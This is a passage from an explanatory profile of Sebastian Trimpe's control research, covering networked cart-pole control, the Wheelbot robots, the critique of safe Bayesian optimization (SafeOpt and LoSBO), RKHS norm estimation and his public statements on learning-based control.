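A simplified version of the proof needs only the single-number example from the section on feedback. Suppose that the error shrinks to 0.7 of its size when a message arrives and grows by a factor of 1.2 when one is lost. If a share *s* of the messages arrives, the squared error changes on average by a factor of

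0.49*s* + 1.44(1 − *s*)

per step. With half the messages arriving, the factor is 0.965 and the error dies out. With 40% arriving, it is 1.06 and the error grows. Multiplying these averages from step to step is valid only if the losses are independent, which is why the network design matters so much to the proof. For the real system, with its delays and several state variables, the calculation becomes a matrix inequality that standard software can check.

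The theorem covers only linear machines whose behaviour doesn't change over time. A pendulum is close to linear while it is nearly upright, but the theorem doesn't account for the limits on the motor's voltage and the length of the track. When there is random noise, the theorem guarantees only that the average squared deviation stays within a limit, which doesn't rule out a rare large deviation.

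The test network had 20 devices spread over 15 by 20 metres of an office building, with up to three hops between them. Two of the devices were attached to real cart-pole systems, in which a cart moves back and forth on a track to keep a pole upright. Three others simulated such systems.

- **Balancing at a distance.** Two remote controllers kept both real poles upright with updates every 45 milliseconds, even while someone carried a controller around. The network lost no messages, and the motors needed less than half of their maximum voltage.
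- **Moving together.** All five carts balanced their poles locally and exchanged positions every 50 milliseconds. When someone held one cart 20 centimetres off centre, the other four moved towards it.
- **Slower updates.** Going from 20 to 50 milliseconds almost tripled the distance the cart travelled, from 3.4 to 9.8 metres. It also reduced the share of time the radio was on from 40% to 15%.
- **Lost messages.** With updates every 20 milliseconds, the pole stayed up when the devices threw away 75% of the messages at random. It also survived gaps of 40 messages in a row, or 0.8 seconds, although these break the proof's assumption of independent losses.

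The 20-millisecond updates and the tolerance of heavy losses come from the last two tests, which used only the easiest case, a pair of devices close to each other. The tests across the whole network used update intervals of 45 and 50 milliseconds, still hundreds of times faster than the tunnel lighting. The published trace of the balancing test lasts 30 seconds, so as with the cube, it gives little information about rare failures.

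In April 2019 the team won the best paper and best demo awards at CPS-IoT Week, a major conference on computer-controlled physical systems, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Intelligent Control Systems*. Trimpe also received the Future Prize of the Ewald Marquardt Stiftung, a German foundation. The IEEE Control Systems Society says he received it "for innovations in control engineering" but doesn't name a particular project. Riseupp's *Distinguished Control Systems Expert and AI Research Leader*, a profile on a marketplace for online courses, dates the prize to 2020.

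### The Wheelbot and its successor

Trimpe's Stuttgart group built the Wheelbot with the institute's robotics workshop. The robot can get up by itself after a fall, whereas a learning robot usually needs someone to pick it up before the next trial. It has two identical wheels, one at each end of its body. The lower wheel drives forwards and backwards, while the upper one, set at a right angle to it, keeps the robot from falling sideways. A motor speeds up or slows down the upper wheel, which pushes the body in the opposite direction.

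*The Wheelbot* (Geist, Fiene and colleagues, 2022) presented a robot for teaching and for testing learning methods. The robot was 22 centimetres tall, weighed 1.4 kilograms and consisted mostly of 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts. It could jump onto a wheel from any position in less than half a second, and two LQR controllers kept it balanced when someone pushed it. It could not yet steer. In the linear model around the upright position, neither motor affects the robot's heading.

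By the time the paper appeared, Trimpe had moved to Aachen, and his institute there built a smaller successor. *The Mini Wheelbot* (Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe, 2025) describes a 13-centimetre aluminium robot that weighs 0.69 kilograms and balances for 45 minutes on one battery. The parts cost $1,200 per robot in a batch of ten. The robot can stand up from any position and do a half flip from lying down, swinging past upright to land balanced on its other wheel.

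The Mini Wheelbot can also steer, which no robot of this type had done before without an extra motor for turning. The controller uses the gyroscopic effect of the spinning wheels. Predicting the robot's motion and optimising a sequence of actions takes a desktop computer several hundred milliseconds per decision. Hose and colleagues calculated 3.5 million such decisions in advance and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network runs on the robot and needs less than 0.3 milliseconds per decision, fast enough for someone to drive the robot with a keyboard. They did not analyse this controller theoretically, so they had no proof that it was stable.

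For balancing, the team used Bayesian optimization again but tuned the gains directly. LQR weights had proved unintuitive, and some of the resulting gains made the robot vibrate in ways the model didn't predict. The new cost function penalized vibration. The robot could stand up by itself after each trial, so the search needed little human help. Over five repetitions, Bayesian optimization did better overall than testing evenly spaced settings and had fewer failures. This is stronger evidence than the single searches on Apollo, though it still comes from one type of robot.

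*The Mini Wheelbot Dataset* (Hose, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) lets other researchers use data from the robot without building one. It contains sensor readings, taken 1,000 times a second, and videos from several Mini Wheelbots on three surfaces. The team kept the crashes in because the moments just before a fall can be especially informative. The neural network steered the robot in 250 runs, 23 of which ended in a crash, about one for every eight minutes of driving. The robot fell in 14 of 104 figure-of-eight runs, but in only 4 of 89 runs in circles. The team chose the runs to get varied data, so these numbers are not a proper test of reliability, but they show that a controller that works well in a demonstration can still fail fairly often.

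## Research on safety guarantees at Aachen, and public statements

The Mini Wheelbot can get up again if it falls during tuning, and the Apollo team stopped any trial that went wrong. But overspeeding can destroy an engine, so anyone tuning one must try only safe settings, without knowing beforehand exactly which ones are safe. Safe Bayesian optimization addresses this problem. In 2024, Trimpe and three colleagues in Aachen argued that its most popular algorithm had lost its safety guarantee in practice, including in some of Trimpe's own earlier work.

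### How SafeOpt explores

Sui and colleagues published the algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. The engineer gives it three things: a threshold that the score must never fall below, at least one setting that is known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the score can change from one setting to the next. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A Gaussian process uses the past trials to predict a score *μ* for every setting, with an uncertainty *σ*. The algorithm draws a band around the prediction, from *μ* − *βσ* to *μ* + *βσ*.
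2. It expands the set of safe settings. Suppose the bottom of the band at a safe setting is 5, the threshold is 3 and the Lipschitz constant is 2. Every setting within a distance of 1 must then score at least 3, so it joins the safe set.
3. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that could be the best and for settings on the edge whose trial could prove further ones safe.
4. It tries the one with the widest band and adds the result to the data.

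If the true score lies inside the band everywhere and in every round, no trial can fall below the threshold. Sui and colleagues proved that a suitable *β* keeps the score inside the band with whatever probability the user chooses, such as 99%. SafeOpt then also finds the best setting it can reach safely. Other researchers have since used algorithms of this type to tune quadcopters and adjust deep brain stimulation for tremor.

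### The missing factor

The proof depends on *β*, but in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, including Trimpe, found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the calculated value with a rule of thumb. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used *β* = 2 for quadcopters in 2016. Baumann, Marco, Turchetta and Trimpe used 3 for robot learning in 2021, and a 2022 paper that Trimpe also co-wrote used 4.

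There were practical reasons for the shortcut. The usual formulas contained a term that is difficult to calculate, and they often gave such a wide band that the algorithm could not explore. A better formula follows from a doctoral thesis published in 2012, but few people in machine learning had used it:

*β* = *B* + (*R*/√*λ*) · √(ln det(*I* + *K*/*λ*) + 2 ln(1/*δ*))

- *B* is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the score function. This norm measures how complex the function is relative to the chosen statistical model.
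- *R* limits the strength of the measurement noise, and *λ* is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes.
- *K* is a matrix that lists how similar the model considers each pair of settings tried so far, and *I* is the identity matrix. Their determinant, det, grows with the number of trials.
- *δ* is the probability of failure that the user accepts.

The first term usually contributes most to *β*. In most of their simulations, Fiedler and colleagues set *B* to 10 and *R*, *λ* and *δ* to 0.01. If the model gives each setting a similarity of 1 with itself, the second term is then about 0.4 after one trial and at most 1.0 after twenty, so *β* is between 10.4 and 11, several times the usual rule-of-thumb values. Under the same conditions, choosing *β* = 3 means assuming a norm between 2 and 2.6.

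Nobody knows how to find a reliable value for *B* in practice. The norm is easy to calculate for a known function built from bumps of the model's standard shape. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3, and two bumps of heights 3 and 4, far apart, have a norm of 5 (the square root of 9 + 16). A function with wiggles narrower than these bumps takes many large bumps that partly cancel out, so its norm is high. But an engineer about to tune a machine doesn't know the function, so can't calculate its norm this way. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number.

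### Two remedies

Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, is the original algorithm with *β* calculated from the formula. This restores the guarantee if *B* is large enough and the statistical model suits the function.

The other, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the RKHS norm from the safety check. It uses the measured value *y*, a limit *E* on the measurement error and the Lipschitz constant *L*. A setting at distance *d* from a past trial counts as safe if

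*y* − *E* − *L d* ≥ threshold

Suppose a trial gives a measured value of 5, the noise is at most 0.2, the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the threshold is 3. The true score at that setting is at least 4.8 and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within a distance of 0.9 is certain to be safe if the noise bound and Lipschitz constant are correct. In their simulations, Fiedler and colleagues doubled the noise bound *E* so that noise could not make a safe trial look like a violation. In the example, this reduces the safe distance to 0.8.

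The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but a bad prediction can only waste a trial. Engineers can therefore adjust *β* freely to get better results. However, they lose SafeOpt's proof that the search will find the best safely reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some unusual cases, but they saw none in their experiments.

### What the simulations showed

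The researchers tested the algorithms on artificial functions with one setting to tune, because they could calculate the true norm of such functions. For the comparison below, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 from the squared exponential kernel, a common model of very smooth functions. Each algorithm ran 10,000 times on each function. A run counts as a violation if at least one of its trials fell below the threshold. Performance is 0% at the threshold and 100% at the function's true maximum.

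| Algorithm | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, *β* = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
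| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Violations occurred in nearly 29% of runs for the worst of the 100 functions, and in about 4% on average. The worst case matters more because an engineer has one machine and needs the guarantee to hold for it, whatever its score function looks like. For the same reason, the average of 0.859% with a norm of 2.5 is not reassuring, even though it is below the accepted 1%.

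An engineer also can't just choose a very high norm to be safe. With twice the correct value, the band was so wide that more than two-thirds of the runs never started. Even the correct norm is not enough if the model is wrong in other ways. In another test, with a rougher class of functions (from a Matérn kernel), the researchers gave the Gaussian process a length scale four times too long. This setting assumes that the score changes much more slowly than it did, and violations occurred again.

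LoSBO's lack of safety violations is limited evidence that it is safe, because the theorem already rules out violations under the test conditions. The researchers calculated each function's steepest slope, added 10%, and knew the true noise limit. The runs therefore mainly tested how well LoSBO explores. It did better than Real-β-SafeOpt on both classes of functions, probably because it could explore with *β* = 2 without risking safety.

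LoSBO and SafeOpt both search a grid of parameter values, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters to tune. For larger problems, the paper offers a variant without a grid, LoS-GP-UCB, and tests it on functions with up to ten parameters.

### Does LoSBO only move the problem?

LoSBO also depends on a Lipschitz constant that someone has to supply. If the true constant in the example is 4 instead of 2, the score at a distance of 0.9 could be as low as 1.2, far below the threshold of 3. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that estimating this constant is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm. Their co-author Dominik Baumann worked with Trimpe on the 2021 paper and on wireless control.

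Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, defend the constant as interpretable to engineers. It limits how sensitive the machine is to a change of setting, and engineers may be able to derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. The paper says that engineers have to judge case by case whether the assumption is justified. Measuring the constant on the machine does not avoid this judgment, because those trials would already have to be safe.

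The LQR cost curve from the Apollo work shows why a Lipschitz constant can be difficult to choose. The curve's slope is about 0.2 at a gain of 0.5 and about 50 at a gain of zero, and a single constant has to cover the steepest part of the range. With a constant of 50, the algorithm can take only very small steps, even where the curve is almost flat. If the range includes the point of instability, where the cost grows without bound, no constant is large enough.

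I think the objection that LoSBO still relies on an unproven number is right, but an engineer can at least check that number against a simulation.

The same is not true of the RKHS norm. In their survey *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), Stenger, Brunzema, Trimpe and colleagues suggest finding the limit with a simulation or a sensitivity analysis, but concede that this "is not trivial". They also report that researchers have used LoSBO to tune the controller for a car's sideways motion.

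The survey is less critical of the rules of thumb. According to the survey, a fixed *β* often invalidates the guarantee but can still make the search usefully cautious, which may be enough where an occasional failure does little harm. Angela Schoellig, who co-wrote the quadcopter paper that used *β* = 2, also co-wrote the survey.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues kept the RKHS norm and tried to estimate it during the search. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and have norms it can calculate. It then sets *B* to a value near the top of those norms. With the settings in their experiments, it may leave out roughly the highest 8%. A neural network can raise the estimate further, but the proof doesn't depend on it. The algorithm also calculates separate norms for small regions, so that a steep part of the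 function doesn't slow down the search everywhere.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low twice. The team also tuned two controller parameters on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm keeps upright. All 30 rounds were safe, and the controller improved considerably.

The proven guarantee is weaker than these results. With the team's settings, it gives 99% confidence that *B* is large enough with a probability of at least 90%. After accounting for the 1% chance that the band fails for other reasons, the probability that the whole search is safe is about 89%. The method replaces a guess about one number with an assumption about what kind of function the machine has. The proof assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access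 to that distribution in practice.

Other researchers have continued work on the band. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers several kinds of measurement noise and criticises most earlier algorithms for fixing *β*. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) presents another algorithm modelled on SafeOpt. Both still require at least one safe starting setting.

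### Fast copies of predictive controllers

The RKHS norm also appears in Trimpe's work on model predictive control. A predictive controller uses a model to work out the best sequence of actions, carries out the first one, then recalculates. The calculation can take too long for a machine's on-board computer, so engineers replace the controller with a fast approximation. The Mini Wheelbot's neural network is one example, but it came without a proof of stability.

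Trimpe and others had worked since 2018 on approximating predictive controllers with guarantees. They first design a controller that remains stable and within its limits as long as every action is off by less than a chosen amount, *ε*. Then they build a fast function that stays within *ε* of this controller. In the early versions, they trained a neural network to imitate the controller and checked its accuracy afterward.

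*Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (2023), which Trimpe wrote with Abdullah Tokmak, Christian Fiedler, Melanie Zeilinger and Johannes Köhler, automates the construction. Its algorithm, ALKIA-X, calculates the controller's decisions at selected states and interpolates between them. The error at a state *x* is at most

*P*(*x*) · RKHS norm of the controller

where *P*(*x*) depends on the model and on where the selected states lie. It can be calculated exactly, but the norm again has to come from somewhere. ALKIA-X extrapolates it with a rule of thumb, so the guarantee has a similar gap to the one that Trimpe and his colleagues criticised in SafeOpt a year later.

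In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) gave this step a firmer basis. The norm of an interpolating function never exceeds the true norm and approaches it as the points get denser. They proved how fast the remaining gap shrinks for a broad class of functions, and they use this rate to estimate the true norm. In 16 test cases with a known norm, the method's upper estimate was too low only once, by less than 0.002%.

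They also applied the method to a controller for a chemical reactor from the ALKIA-X paper. The estimated norm was about 46, and the permitted error *ε* was 0.0051. *P*(*x*) would therefore have to stay below about 0.00011 everywhere, which takes a dense set of points. An interpolation from only 50 points met the much looser error bound at every point of a fine grid.

Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the norm from finitely many points remains partly heuristic. The method also needs exact values, safe access to the whole function and a dense grid, which had up to 6,561 points for two inputs in their tests. These requirements are feasible for a controller that exists as a computer calculation, because sampling it can't damage anything, but not for an engineer who has only a few noisy trials on a real engine.

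### Public statements

Most of Trimpe's public statements are about the same problem, including his phrase "machine learning for machines" and his comparison with chess in the IAV interview. His former group in Stuttgart treated guarantees as essential for physical systems that learn.

Trimpe's fullest recent statement is *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on which he is one of four lead authors. It argues that machine learning and control theory need each other. Learning can handle machines and tasks too complicated to model by hand, but it often needs a lot of data and struggles to meet strict safety requirements. Control theory supplies structure that reduces the amount of data needed and makes proofs possible. The tutorial's overview lists no built-in guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model, while a controller tuned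 by Bayesian optimization can inherit guarantees from its structure.

The tutorial also gives an example in which safety speeds up learning. A program learns by trial and error to swing up a pole on a cart, while a safety filter changes any action that would take the cart out of its permitted range. With the filter, the cart stayed in range and the program needed fewer interactions to learn the task. This is only one example on a standard test problem, but LoSBO's results also suggest that safety can speed up learning.

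In their 2025 paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe wrote more bluntly that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical bound on the RKHS norm.

Trimpe does not appear to have made public statements about wider AI risk or regulation.

Both 2026 surveys call for shared test problems, so that researchers can compare methods fairly. Stenger and colleagues have started a collection of tuning tasks called TuneControl, which others can add to. Schoellig and colleagues want comparisons to cover safety, the amount of data and the prior knowledge a method needs, as well as performance. Of the 182 papers they counted in ten years of conference sessions they organised on learning-based control, only 38 came with open-source code. The Robotics Institute Germany, which the federal research ministry funds,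 supported Trimpe's work on both surveys.
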